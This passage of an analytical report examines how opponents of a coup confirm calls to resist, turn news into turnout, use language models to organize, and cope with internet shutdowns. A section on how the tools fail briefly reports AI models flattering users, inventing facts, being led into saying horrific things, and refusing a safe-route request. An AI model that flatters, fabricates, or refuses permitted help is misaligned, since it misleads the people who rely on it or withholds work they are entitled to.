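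Suppose the viewer then sees two confirmations, each nine times as likely if the video is genuine as if it is fake. They might come from a reporter outside the parliament and from the leader's deputy, live on another channel. If they are independent, the odds become 1.5 × 9 × 9 = 121.5 to 1, or about 99 per cent. Almost all of the gain comes from the confirmations, because without the viewer's own judgement the probability would still be 81/82, also about 99 per cent. If the deputy had only seen the reporter's post and repeated it, the second confirmation would add nothing and the probability would be 93 per cent. Similarly, ten accounts sharing the same video provide little more evidence than one account sharing it.

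The starting odds matter just as much. If a viewer starts out thinking a coup in a stable democracy is a thousand-to-one event, the same evidence raises the probability to only about 11 per cent, and it takes two more confirmations of equal strength to reach 91 per cent. Lee was in roughly that position when his wife showed him her phone.

But people can act before the probability that the coup is real reaches 91 per cent. If missing a real coup is nine times as bad as a wasted trip, it makes sense to set off once the probability is above 10 per cent and keep checking on the way. A higher standard makes sense for anything dangerous, such as standing in front of a vehicle or going to an address the police might have chosen to arrest whoever turns up.

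### Ways of confirming, from the quickest to the slowest

The quickest confirmation is for a well-known person to appear live on several channels at once, as Erdoğan did by FaceTime and Lee did by livestream. A forger would have to imitate that person convincingly in real time and keep the real one from objecting. Leaders can prepare by publicizing their accounts, naming deputies who will speak if they cannot, and agreeing on passwords with local organizers. But live video can still be faked. Müller and Choong mention a fraud in which criminals obtained $25 million by posing as a company's chief financial officer on a video call. A leader who has been detained cannot appear at all, and viewers may mistake a sick leader for a fake.

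Physical presence is harder to forge. Anyone near the National Assembly on the night of 3 December could see the helicopters, and people can recognise a neighbour who knocks on the door. Checking in person takes longer because people have to travel, and those far from the capital must rely on someone who is there. A party with a trusted member in each district, like the AKP in Turkey, can get a first-hand report quickly if members have agreed beforehand whom to ask. Seeing troops does not by itself confirm a takeover, since soldiers on a bridge could be responding to a bomb threat, and their presence does not reveal who sent them.

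Independent news outlets can put several such reports together. They need reporters on the spot and, ideally, more than one way to publish. They are slower than a livestream, as the journalist who refreshed the news sites in Seoul found, and they are an obvious target for plotters. Yoon's decree placed all media under the control of the Martial Law Command, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Once plotters control the main broadcasters, the same announcement on four channels counts as only one source. Hackers can also control what an outlet publishes, so the central banker's suspicion in Seoul was reasonable.

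Digital signatures let people check who signed a message without relying on anyone's face or on a broadcaster. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. Software uses the secret key and the message to produce a signature, and anyone with the verification key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. As the ACLU explains, changing a single bit of the file makes the signature invalid. A phone that already has the software and the right key can do the check instantly, even without the internet. Signatures come so late in this list because most people's phones have neither.

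Most of the work is therefore preparation. A party would have to publish its verification key months ahead, in enough places that nobody could quietly replace it, and get members to install software that checks signatures against it. It is better to sign a short written statement than a video, because platforms compress videos, which changes their bits and invalidates the signature. The statement should include the date and time, or an opponent could recirculate an old call. If the only copy of the secret key is in an office that soldiers have occupied, the party can no longer sign statements or, worse, the soldiers can sign them in its name. Splitting the key so that any three of five trusted people can sign together protects against one lost share or one arrest. Even then, a valid signature proves only that someone used the key, and they may have been forced to.

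In early 2024, after robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote, the White House's AI adviser said the White House might cryptographically verify videos of the president (SC Media's *Deepfake-proofing the president*). This would help people recognize a forged surrender. In a self-coup, the leader controls the key used to sign official statements, so parliaments, courts and opposition parties need their own keys.

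Content credentials are signed records that a camera or editing program attaches to a photograph or recording, showing where the file came from and how it has been edited. A checking tool later compares the record with the file. C2PA, an industry coalition that Microsoft co-founded, writes the standard. The witness needs a suitable device before the takeover begins, and Young and colleagues judge that ordinary offline cameras cannot produce high-confidence results. Current phones come closer because they protect their signing keys better.

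Platforms often remove the record when a file is posted. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight large platforms, and all eight removed it, according to the article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Indicator audited more than 200 AI images and videos and found that even LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled only 67 per cent, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

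Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found deeper faults. They replaced the time stamp on a signed image without the checking tools detecting it. They also changed the location on a photograph from a Google Pixel phone, which would be enough to make a picture of soldiers appear to come from another city. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate after a demonstration in which the camera signed an AI image, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the system yet for journalism or legal evidence.

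Young and colleagues are more hopeful about the standard, but they describe an attack that would help consolidators. Someone takes a genuine photograph, uses an AI tool to alter an unimportant corner, and reposts it. The new credentials truthfully record an AI edit, and a careless platform labels the whole picture as AI-generated. Missing credentials can mislead too. Most genuine footage of a coup will come from people whose phones don't attach credentials, and that footage will look suspect if the public learns to expect them.

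### False alarms

None of these methods would have stopped the crowd that broke into the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. President Donald Trump had spent two months telling his supporters that the election was stolen, and the call to come to Washington really was from him. On 8 January 2023, supporters of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed the congress, the supreme court and the presidential palace in Brasília, a week after his elected successor took office. Many in both crowds knew who was calling them but wrongly believed that they were resisting a seizure of power through a stolen election.

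Checking an accusation of fraud through recounts, election officials and courts takes days or weeks. American courts had rejected dozens of lawsuits from Trump and his allies before the attack in Washington, but by then many of his supporters did not trust the courts. Opponents of a real coup may also have good reason to distrust official bodies, so a useful test is whether the seizure consists of public acts that people can check for themselves. Yoon's seizure consisted of a televised declaration, a decree banning parliament's activities, and soldiers at parliament's doors, which anyone could check whatever they thought of him. A claim of hidden fraud can't be checked this way on the first night. The test would miss a slow takeover like Venezuela's, but it would have ruled out the calls to resist in Washington and Brasília.

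A false alarm can also set off a real seizure. According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, Yoon seems to have been drawn to far-right theories of election fraud, and came to see martial law as legitimate. Fabricated evidence of an emergency could similarly persuade another leader, or serve as a pretext. In October 2026, manipulated images exaggerated North Korean military activity near the border. Park (2026), in *AI deepfakes of North Korean troops expose South Korea's crisis response risks*, warns that such fabrications could spread before the authorities establish what has happened.

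### Who loses more time when nobody can be believed

General distrust delays the opponents more than the plotters in most cases, because the opponents have to convince strangers, while the plotters already know one another. The plotters also gain from every person who stays at home to wait for better information. If doubt had delayed the opponents in Seoul by 20 minutes at the start and the soldiers not at all, the soldiers would have had about 45 minutes inside the Assembly building before the vote instead of 25. Corrections may also come too late. Taiwan aims to answer deepfakes within two hours, a practice The Cipher Brief recommends to other democracies, but two hours after Yoon's address began, soldiers were about to try the Assembly's doors.

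Distrust can hurt plotters who depend on a bluff. An anonymous announcement that the army has taken over, like the one in Turkey, is less useful if viewers assume it is fake. A rumour of mass defections may also unsettle commanders even if nobody can confirm it. A president carrying out a self-coup has less to fear from distrust, because officials already take orders from the president's office and can confirm them by telephone.

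AI can therefore make this task slower for opponents. If checking a call took five minutes before convincing fakes existed and takes fifteen now, opponents do it at a third of their former speed. Detectors recover some of the lost time, but the best remedies are a known deputy, a trusted person in each district and a key published in advance. Opponents have to arrange all of these before anyone acts.

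## Turning news into turnout

Someone who believes a takeover is real may still stay home. Standing outside a parliament is far more dangerous for the first ten people than for the ten-thousandth, so most people want to know who else is going before they go. How much opponents gain from faster news depends on whether it changes people's decisions about going.

### How a crowd starts, or fails to start

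In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model of how crowds form. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 goes out alone, the person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, and each new protester brings out the next until all 100 are in the street. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still go out but nobody would follow, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

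The economist Timur Kuran later applied similar reasoning to revolutions. People who oppose a regime hide their opposition while few others are protesting, so neither the rulers nor their opponents can tell how close the country is to an uprising.

Faster messages help the first group a great deal but don't help the second, which has no new arrivals to report. Suppose word of each new arrival takes ten minutes to reach the next person. The first group then needs 99 steps, or sixteen and a half hours, to bring everybody out. If phones cut each step to one minute, it needs only 99 minutes, which is ten times faster.

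A credible promise can help both groups. If everyone believes that 60 others are coming, the 61 people with thresholds of 60 or less set out at once, and the rest follow. A party can make such a promise by showing how many of its members are already on their way.

Real crowds are probably less fragile than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. In the second group, one extra person coming out on impulse would restart the process. If each of the other 99 people has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63 per cent.

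### Mobile phones in Africa and a social network in Russia

Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, combined data on mobile coverage across Africa between 1998 and 2012 with data on where protests happened and who took part. Mobile phones helped to bring about mass protest, but only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and gave up less by taking part. Phone companies may have expanded fastest in places where protest was going to increase anyway, so a working-paper version also uses a second method, based on how trends in coverage differed between areas. The effects it estimates are if anything larger.

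A coup, like a downturn, gives many people a new grievance at the same time. But a coup makes protest more dangerous, whereas people give up less to protest during a downturn. The African result therefore suggests that phones amplify existing anger, but it doesn't show whether they do so when soldiers are in the street.

The best-known evidence on social media comes from VK, a Russian network similar to Facebook. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies the protests of December 2011 in 625 Russian cities. Comparing cities with more and fewer VK users could mislead, because the same things that draw people to VK might also make them protest. The paper therefore uses a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control helps separate cause from coincidence. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, had studied at Saint Petersburg State University,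 and cities that had sent more students there while Durov was enrolled later had more VK users. The paper compares these cities with ones that had sent students slightly earlier or later.

The same three economists later had to correct this finding. *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) reports that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. This made the cities' distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg wrong, and the analysis had to adjust for those distances. With the right coordinates, the two distances were almost perfectly correlated, and the statistical link between student numbers and VK use nearly vanished. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of that link and which economists usually want above 10, fell from 11 to 0.7.

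Enikolopov and colleagues consider this a technical problem caused by adjusting for two nearly identical distances at once. They prefer driving distances, which raise the F-statistic to 14. Their explanation is plausible. The link also mostly returns if they drop one of the two distances, and cities that had sent more students in Durov's years had more protests even with both corrected distances included.

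In the estimate that uses driving distances, 10 per cent more VK users made a protest in a city about 4 percentage points more likely, when 13 per cent of the cities had one, and raised the number of protesters by roughly 18 per cent. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 1.5 to 11 percentage points for the likelihood of a protest and from about 1 to 62 per cent for the number of protesters. A plain comparison of cities, without the student data, gives an effect on the likelihood of protest only an eighth as large.

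VK seems to have increased protest by making it easier for people to coordinate, not by turning them against the government. Support for the government was higher where VK was more widespread, and people there were no more likely to tell a survey that they might take part in a protest. The effect also depended on VK use passing a threshold, and cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. A leader can call for resistance on many channels, but the people who respond need to find one another, which is easier if they have agreed on one place to look.

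### When news of a bigger crowd keeps people at home

People with a phone can learn where to go, how bad the situation is and how many others are going. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Protests as Strategic Games* that studies of phones and social networks cannot separate the effects of these three kinds of information. They tested the effect of information about turnout on its own, using the march that Hong Kong's democracy movement held every 1 July.

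A week before the 2016 march, researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go, and paid small bonuses for accurate guesses about how many of the others planned to. Seventeen per cent did. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after the march they asked the students whether they had gone. The experiment was completed by 1,234 students.

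Students were less likely to go when they learned that more people were coming than they had guessed, the opposite of what the threshold model predicts. Those who had guessed too low raised their estimate of turnout after learning the true figure, and their attendance was 2.1 percentage points lower than that of similar students who had not learned it. For students who had guessed too high, learning the figure lowered their estimate and raised their attendance by 6.4 points.

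These percentages come from only 37 marchers. Of the students who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who learned the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not learn it. Of those who had guessed too low, 8 of 585 marched, compared with 10 of 288. The second difference is only marginally significant. When Cantoni and colleagues reassigned the information at random 10,000 times in a simulation, they got similar significance levels, so the small numbers alone do not explain the pattern. The students reported their own attendance, but a separate test suggested that they answered sensitive political questions honestly, except for those about violence.

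The result has several possible explanations. If a march needs a certain number of people to be effective, anyone who expects it to reach that number can stay home and still benefit, which economists call free-riding. The students also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Joining a small march is also a stronger sign of commitment, which matters to people with very political friends.

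### Encouragement or free-riding

A larger crowd can make each person in it safer or less safe, depending on how the authorities respond. Suppose police arrest 100 people whenever they break up a protest. In a partly free city, they break up 1 per cent of marches of 1,000 people but half of marches of 10,000. A marcher's risk of arrest is then 0.1 per cent (0.01 × 100/1,000) in the small march and 0.5 per cent (0.5 × 100/10,000) in the large one. If soldiers instead break up every march, whatever its size, and also arrest 100 people, the risk is 10 per cent in the small march and 1 per cent in the large one, so news that more people are coming is a reason to go.

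Cantoni and colleagues argue that free-riding is most likely in long-running movements under governments that allow some protest, and that encouragement is more likely in a single confrontation that will either bring down the rulers or end in defeat. They did not test this. Their argument fits the first night of a coup well, because people who stay at home may have no second march to join, and the consolidators are unlikely to tolerate even a small crowd.

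Free-riding could still matter on such a night. In Seoul, a television viewer who saw thousands of people at the National Assembly's gates might reasonably have concluded that one more wasn't needed. Organizers can reduce this risk by announcing what is still needed, such as people to block the back entrance, as well as how many have come.

The usefulness of a lie about turnout also depends on whether encouragement or free-riding is stronger. If encouragement is stronger, the consolidators gain by understating turnout and the opponents gain by exaggerating it. If free-riding is stronger, the opponents could reduce their own turnout by exaggerating it.

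### Friends and strangers

It also matters who the other protesters are. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues describe another experiment at the same university, with 849 students and the marches of 2017 and 2018. They offered some students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the 2017 crowd, which required attending the march. The share of participants who received the offer varied between groups of students taking the same subject in the same year, from none or almost none to half or three quarters.

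The offer raised attendance in 2017 regardless of how many others in the group received it. A year later, attendance was still higher only among students who had received it along with at least half of their group. These students had made more friends who were politically active and were by far the most likely to carry out their plans to protest. There was no convincing evidence that their political views had changed.

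Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier experiment by distinguishing friends from strangers. One more person seems less necessary when thousands of strangers march, but having friends there makes going more enjoyable and easier to arrange, and staying away more awkward. This fits Istanbul in 2016, where more than half of those who went out before Erdoğan's call belonged to his party and so probably had people to go with.

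If opponents do not win on the first night, they need people to keep taking part. A strike or a series of marches needs the same people to come back, and the experiment suggests that they will if they came with people they knew. Noam Yuchtman, who worked on both experiments, told the American Economic Association that social media might help hold such groups together, though the research did not examine this.

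### From intention to the street

None of these studies looked at resistance to a coup, and none measured how many minutes a message saved. The African and Russian studies compare places with more and less access to a technology, and most of the protests they count were not attempts to stop soldiers. The Hong Kong marches were legal, and people knew the date a year ahead. All the data predate today's AI, so they cannot show whether a language model persuades people better than a leaflet, or what happens to turnout when the authorities cut the internet.

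They do show that a march can lose many of the people who planned to join it. Before the 2016 march, 17 per cent of the students said they would go or probably would, but only 3 per cent went. One reason may be that a well-known bookseller who was due to lead the march withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety. Citywide turnout was about 26,000, while the day before the students had expected more than 140,000 on average.

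If opponents of a coup lost people at the same rate, they would need about 28,000 promises to get 5,000 people to a parliament's gates. AI could help them contact that many people within minutes. But if each person had a friend to go with, and half of those who promised showed up as a result, 10,000 promises would be enough. The real rates on the night of a coup could be much higher or lower.

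## Organizing and translating with language models

Opponents who need thousands of promises in one evening must first read incoming reports, write an appeal, translate it, answer questions and assign tasks to volunteers. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write plausible text of its own, can do much of this in seconds. An AI agent, which is a model connected to other software, can also send the messages and update the list of volunteers.

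Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab discussed these uses with activists, social scientists and technologists at workshops in December 2024 and December 2025. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) covers the first workshop, and *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) covers the second.

### What a model can do for organizers

On the night of a takeover, a political party's members send in hundreds of messages, photographs and rumours. A model can sort them by place and time within a minute or two and point out contradictions. But it cannot observe events itself, and if forty people forward the same post, it will be counted as forty sightings in a careless summary.

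Once a leader has approved a statement, a model can turn it into a text message, a radio script and a press release. It can also translate the statement, though better into some languages than others. Models learn a language from text, and many minority languages have little of it online. Participants at the first workshop said a significant hurdle was that tools are missing or do not work in less common languages. A model will therefore probably do well at translating an appeal into English or French for foreign newspapers, but it is more likely to make mistakes in one for a rural minority. Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025) reports that an initiative called Masakhane is training open-source models in Swahili and regional dialects to help with this.

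The most dangerous mistakes in an alert are small ones, such as a missing "not" or the wrong gate name. Organizers who can't reach a speaker of the language can ask a second model to translate the text back and compare the result with the original. This catches many mistakes, but both models may misunderstand the same word, and organizers still won't know whether the message sounds like something a neighbour would write.

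Matching volunteers to tasks mostly means comparing lists. An AI agent with a list of who owns a van, who speaks which language and who lives near which bridge can fill a night's rota in minutes and redo it when somebody drops out. The list is dangerous to keep, because police who get hold of it will know whom to arrest.

American election campaigns already use AI to follow up with people by text. According to Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over when the recipient replies. The head of Convos, one company selling the service, promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language. Organizers who had used such chatbots told the second Harvard workshop they were surprised by how many people responded well, even when those people knew that no human was writing. The organizers suspected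 that people liked feeling heard.

Legal first aid includes telling people what to say if police arrest them, finding them a lawyer and drafting petitions. In an April 2025 talk with the same title as the first workshop report, Chenoweth said that movements have a huge demand for such help, and that legal documents also put abuses on the public record. But after a seizure of power, the rules may change the same evening, and a model's answers may not reflect the new decree. It would be safer to have a lawyer write a one-page guide and restrict the model to answering from it.

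Organizers can also use a model to test their plans. They describe a plan, the model simulates how an authoritarian government might respond, and they look for weak points before anyone is in danger. This takes preparation, so it suits the months before a seizure better than the first night. Chenoweth and colleagues warn that governments may be rehearsing against movements in the same way.

The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), an essay by Alex Gladstein, makes the boldest claim about time savings. It says that dissidents can now plan, research and build complex products in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, at a thousandth of the cost. The essay offers no measurements, and the foundation trains activists to use agents. Savings on this scale are plausible for a website or an annual report, but very little that opponents do on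 the first night of a coup would have taken weeks without AI.

### Timing a multilingual alert

Suppose a party wants to warn its members, in the national language and four others, that soldiers are surrounding parliament. The times in this table are invented, and each step starts when the one before it ends.

| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarize the first reports | 10 | 2 |
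| Telephone two trusted people on the spot | 10 | 10 |
| Draft the alert | 8 | 1 |
| Get the leader's approval | 5 | 5 |
| Find a speaker of each of the four languages | 30 | 30 |
| Translate | 10 | 1 |
| Have the speakers check the translations | 4 | 4 |
| Adapt the text for each channel and send it | 8 | 2 |
| Wait until half the members have seen it | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** |

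The model makes its four jobs between four and ten times as fast, but the whole alert becomes only 1.43 times as fast. The longest step is the search for speakers, which is unnecessary if the party has a telephone list of speakers who have agreed to be on call. With that list, the alert takes 70 minutes without AI and 40 with it. On these figures, the list saves as much time as the model, and having both makes the alert 2.5 times as fast as having neither. A better model would save little more time, because the model accounts for only six of the remaining 40 minutes.

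A party without such a list could send the machine translations unchecked and finish in 36 minutes instead of 70, but sending them unchecked is a serious risk when the message directs people towards soldiers. It would be better to send the national-language version as soon as it is ready, after 20 minutes, and each translation once a speaker has read it.

### What movements have done so far

Belarus's opposition used a chatbot to speak to people inside the country, where its politicians could not. Before the tightly controlled parliamentary election of February 2024, exiles led by Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya presented a virtual candidate called Yas Gaspadar, which explained the opposition's programme and answered questions. It described itself as a 35-year-old from Minsk, Semafor reported, and its creators announced that an AI candidate had appeared on the lists for the first time. But according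 to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the candidate, which ran on ChatGPT, was not on the ballot paper.

Tsikhanouskaya's best argument for the chatbot candidate was that nobody could arrest it. In an opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank on European policy, Joshua Stein argues that the campaign's genius was using the world's interest in AI to draw attention to a fraudulent election. If so, a second chatbot candidate would probably achieve less, because it would no longer be news.

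In Venezuela, AI made journalists' work safer but did little to make it faster. After the disputed election of July 2024, the government arrested 11 media workers in about a month. Rueda (2024), in *Venezuelan journalists use AI to avoid government scrutiny*, describes a four-minute newscast with two AI-generated presenters, El Pana and La Chama, which about 20 independent news sites posted on their social media accounts. Journalists still did the reporting and wrote the scripts, but the avatars let them publish without showing their faces.

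Kenya's protests against the 2024 finance bill are the best example of AI saving people time. In June 2024 a developer, Kelvin Onkundi, released Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot based on ChatGPT that answered questions about the bill (Musau, 2024, *This Kenyan-made ChatGPT tool answers your questions about the 2024 Finance Bill*). He later added a parliamentary committee's 300-page report. At two minutes a page, reading that report would take ten hours, while the chatbot could answer a question about it in seconds. Another chatbot listed corruption cases involving politicians. But a tax bill is unusually long, and protesters had weeks to discuss this one, whereas a decree of martial law may fit on one page that people can read for themselves.

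People did much of the other work. Kenya has 43 ethnic communities with their own languages, and Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using AI in their anti-government fight* (2024) describes how protesters asked one another for TikTok videos explaining the bill in local languages. Sign-language interpreters joined in. Of 25 million posts about the protests, only 2.8 per cent were original and almost 90 per cent were retweets, according to an analysis cited by Global Voices. The message spread through people sharing others' posts, so a tool for writing more posts would have done little to speed it up.

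The protests forced President William Ruto to give up the bill, and more than 50 people died in that year's unrest. Reports on the chatbots describe their functions but give no user numbers, so they don't establish whether anyone marched because of the chatbots. Suspicious or paid pro-government accounts posted identical texts and AI-generated images within minutes of one another to drown out the protesters. In 2025 the software engineer Rose Njeri faced charges under Kenya's cybercrime law for building a tool that automatically emailed objections to parliament's finance committee.

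By 2026 activists were moving from chatbots to AI agents. That spring the Human Rights Foundation set up an "Agent Camp" to teach human-rights defenders to use agents. In June it brought machines to the Oslo Freedom Forum so that leading dissidents could try building their own tools. The essay describing these efforts is enthusiastic about what the dissidents could make, but does not report that any of it changed the outcome of a campaign.

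### Why changing minds is not the same as filling a square

Researchers have measured AI's power to persuade much more carefully than its usefulness to organizers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

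Additional training to make a model persuasive increased its effect on people's opinions by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. These increases are relative, so if a conversation with an ordinary model moved opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 per cent increase would make that about 15 points. The methods worked by making models present more information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

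Later models are even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

AI's ability to persuade people helps opponents less than it seems to, because most people who stay at home during a coup don't need to change their minds. Suppose 800,000 people in a city of a million already oppose the takeover and 20,000 of them, or 2.5 per cent, are willing to go out. If AI convinces another 50,000 people and the same share go out, the crowd grows by 1,250. If organizers instead raise the share of the original opponents who go out to 3.5 per cent, it grows by 8,000. The research on VK is consistent with this, since the network seems to have increased protest without turning its users against the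 government. Changing opinions matters more after a self-coup by a popular leader, because many people may approve of it at first.

People also have to reply before a conversation can persuade them. In Wisconsin, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of a judicial candidate, and just over 10,000, or about 1 per cent, replied, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. A partner at the company Vector Political told Javaid that 2.5 million texts had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, also about 1 per cent. These are the organizations' own figures. A party writing to its own members during a coup should get a much higher reply rate than a campaign writing to strangers about an election.

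Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that political texts have only a small effect on turnout, even though voting is safe and takes little time. More campaigns are trying the method anyway. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a congressional candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but uses chatbots to text voters.

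The loss of accuracy probably harms opponents more than consolidators. Opponents are asking people to take risks based on what they say, and one false claim gives the consolidators a reason to dismiss the true ones. Consolidators who control the main broadcasters can keep repeating a false claim after somebody has disproved it.

### Are movements behind?

Participants at both Harvard workshops thought democracy movements were adopting AI more slowly than their opponents. Those at the second agreed that authoritarian governments were already benefiting from AI in surveillance and disinformation, and that refusing to use it would leave movements further behind. They also agreed that people should keep control of strategy and values, and use AI for well-defined, laborious tasks such as collecting information, drafting and the logistics of outreach.

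They disagreed about how far AI should influence strategy, and whether it would bring organizers closer to their communities or replace contact with people. They also saw a conflict between letting activists experiment quickly and building a few tools carefully. Quick experiments keep movements up to date, but each group repeats the others' mistakes and nobody measures the results. The lab planned to rigorously evaluate promising tools in the autumn and winter of 2026.

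The lag has several explanations. Chenoweth, in *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, suggests that activists often don't know what the tools can do for them, and that this may matter more than any dislike of algorithms. Kerley, Miller and Campagnucci (2024), in *Leveraging AI for Democracy*, emphasize that governments and companies have more money and better access to large datasets. *Closing the Gap*, by CANVAS, which trains activists in nonviolent methods, puts the lag at a year or more after a technology becomes widely available. In CANVAS's survey of activists and partners, 97.1 per cent wanted to learn more about using AI, so unwillingness does not seem to be the obstacle, at least among people already in touch with the organization.

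Gladstein argues, by contrast, that AI may help dissidents more than rulers, because rulers already have publicists, designers and investigators, while dissidents typically have none. This is a good argument about what opponents could gain, but a party that has never learned to use an agent works no faster, even on a task the agent could speed up fourfold.

The workshops mostly compared people resisting a seizure of power with established governments. Officers who have just seized a television station may be no better prepared to use AI than the people resisting them. A president carrying out a self-coup is in a much stronger position, because the state's data and staff are available from the start.

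### How the tools fail

Invented facts are hard to notice because they read as smoothly as true ones. A model may make up a meeting time, and organizers may learn of the mistake only when people arrive at an empty square. People can also deliberately make a public chatbot misbehave. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a company that organizes for progressive campaigns, told Javaid that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice. Consolidators could do the same to an opposition party's chatbot and publish the screenshots. On the first night, it would be safer to limit the chatbot to answers that a person has approved.

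Flattery is harder to detect because organizers hear what they hoped to hear. Chenoweth and colleagues warn that models tend to agree with their users whatever the merits of the question. An organizer can test for this by describing two opposite plans in separate conversations, presenting each as their own. If the model praises both, its praise is not evidence that either plan is good.

Generic strategy is easier to recognize, because it would suit any country and mentions no local union, garrison or road. But detailed advice can still be wrong. In the April 2025 talk, Chenoweth pointed out that a model trained on the history of civil resistance would learn mainly from the past 125 years, and that movements have been succeeding less often recently. Governments may now know how to defeat methods that worked sixty years ago.

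Organizers who ask a commercial model to improve their plan give the plan to a company, and a government may be able to force the company to hand it over. The organizers may not learn that their chat log was exposed until the police arrive. The Human Rights Foundation's app lets activists choose between a leading commercial model, whose provider can read everything they type, and a model running in a sealed part of a server that the cloud operator cannot read. The second option protects the text on the server, but not on a phone that soldiers have seized and unlocked.

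A refusal is obvious at once, but it can come at a bad moment. A model might refuse to suggest a safe route past a roadblock because of its provider's rules against helping with violence or evading the police. The provider might also close the account, or a government might cut off access, which is one reason to have a model that runs offline. Organizers can test the requests they expect to make in advance and keep a second model ready.

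Weaker personal ties take the longest to show. The Hong Kong students who kept marching a year later had made more politically active friends, but if a chatbot makes all the follow-up calls, members may never meet. Participants at the second Harvard workshop also worried that AI would take over the repetitive work through which newcomers learn to organize. A party could instead have an AI agent find members who live on the same street, and have one of them knock on the others' doors.

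## Coping with an internet shutdown

Most of the tools described so far need an internet connection. A party that depends on a commercial language model, a chatbot and a livestream loses all three if the authorities cut the network. Hackett (2021), writing in Fortune, observed that coup plotters in the last century tended to seize the television stations, and that Myanmar's army had updated the method by cutting the internet. Plotters can use a broadcast to make their success look settled, and a shutdown helps them by preventing people from showing one another that the outcome is still in doubt.

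### Kinds of shutdown and who carries them out

Shutdowns range from blocking one app to disconnecting a country. People can get round some blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere so that the local block does not apply.

| Kind | What stops working | What people can still use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform block | Particular apps or sites | The rest of the internet, and often the blocked apps through a VPN | Nepal, September 2025 |
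| Throttling | Livestreams and video first, then almost everything | Phone calls and ordinary text messages | Togo, July to September 2025 |
| Mobile data cut | The internet on phones | Calls, ordinary texts and fixed lines | Myanmar, from March 2021 |
| Full blackout | All internet access, and sometimes phone calls | Radio, loudspeakers and visits in person | Afghanistan, September 2025 |

A government can seldom shut down the internet with a single switch. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) found that in Africa the order usually comes from the top of the executive, sometimes through the telecommunications regulator or the police. The staff of phone companies and internet providers then have to carry it out. In Guinea in 2007, the first known case on the continent, the president had only four providers to instruct.

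An internet shutdown is quicker when only a few companies provide access. In *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) explains that a country with one mobile provider, or with only two fibre-optic cables to the rest of the world, is easy to disconnect, while the United States would be hard to disconnect. Plotters who have no lawful authority yet may have to send soldiers to each company, which is practical with four companies but much less so with hundreds. Every engineer who stalls gives the plotters' opponents more time online.

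The digital rights organization Access Now keeps the most widely used count of internet shutdowns. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio report at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Of the 2025 shutdowns, 64 in 19 countries occurred during protests or political instability. The total includes both blackouts and milder measures, such as Albania's one-year ban on TikTok. In January 2026, Uganda's government cut internet access during an election, and Iran's government imposed one of the country's longest and most complete blackouts during mass protests. In October 2026, Rosson and Anthonio reported in *Deliberately forgotten* that shutdowns with no end date were becoming more common every year.

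### Myanmar, February to April 2021

Myanmar is the best-documented case of people using internet shutdowns to secure power they had just seized. ISP-Myanmar's *What Matters No. 24* (2021) reports that about 23.65 million people, almost half the population, used the internet, and for many of them the internet meant Facebook.

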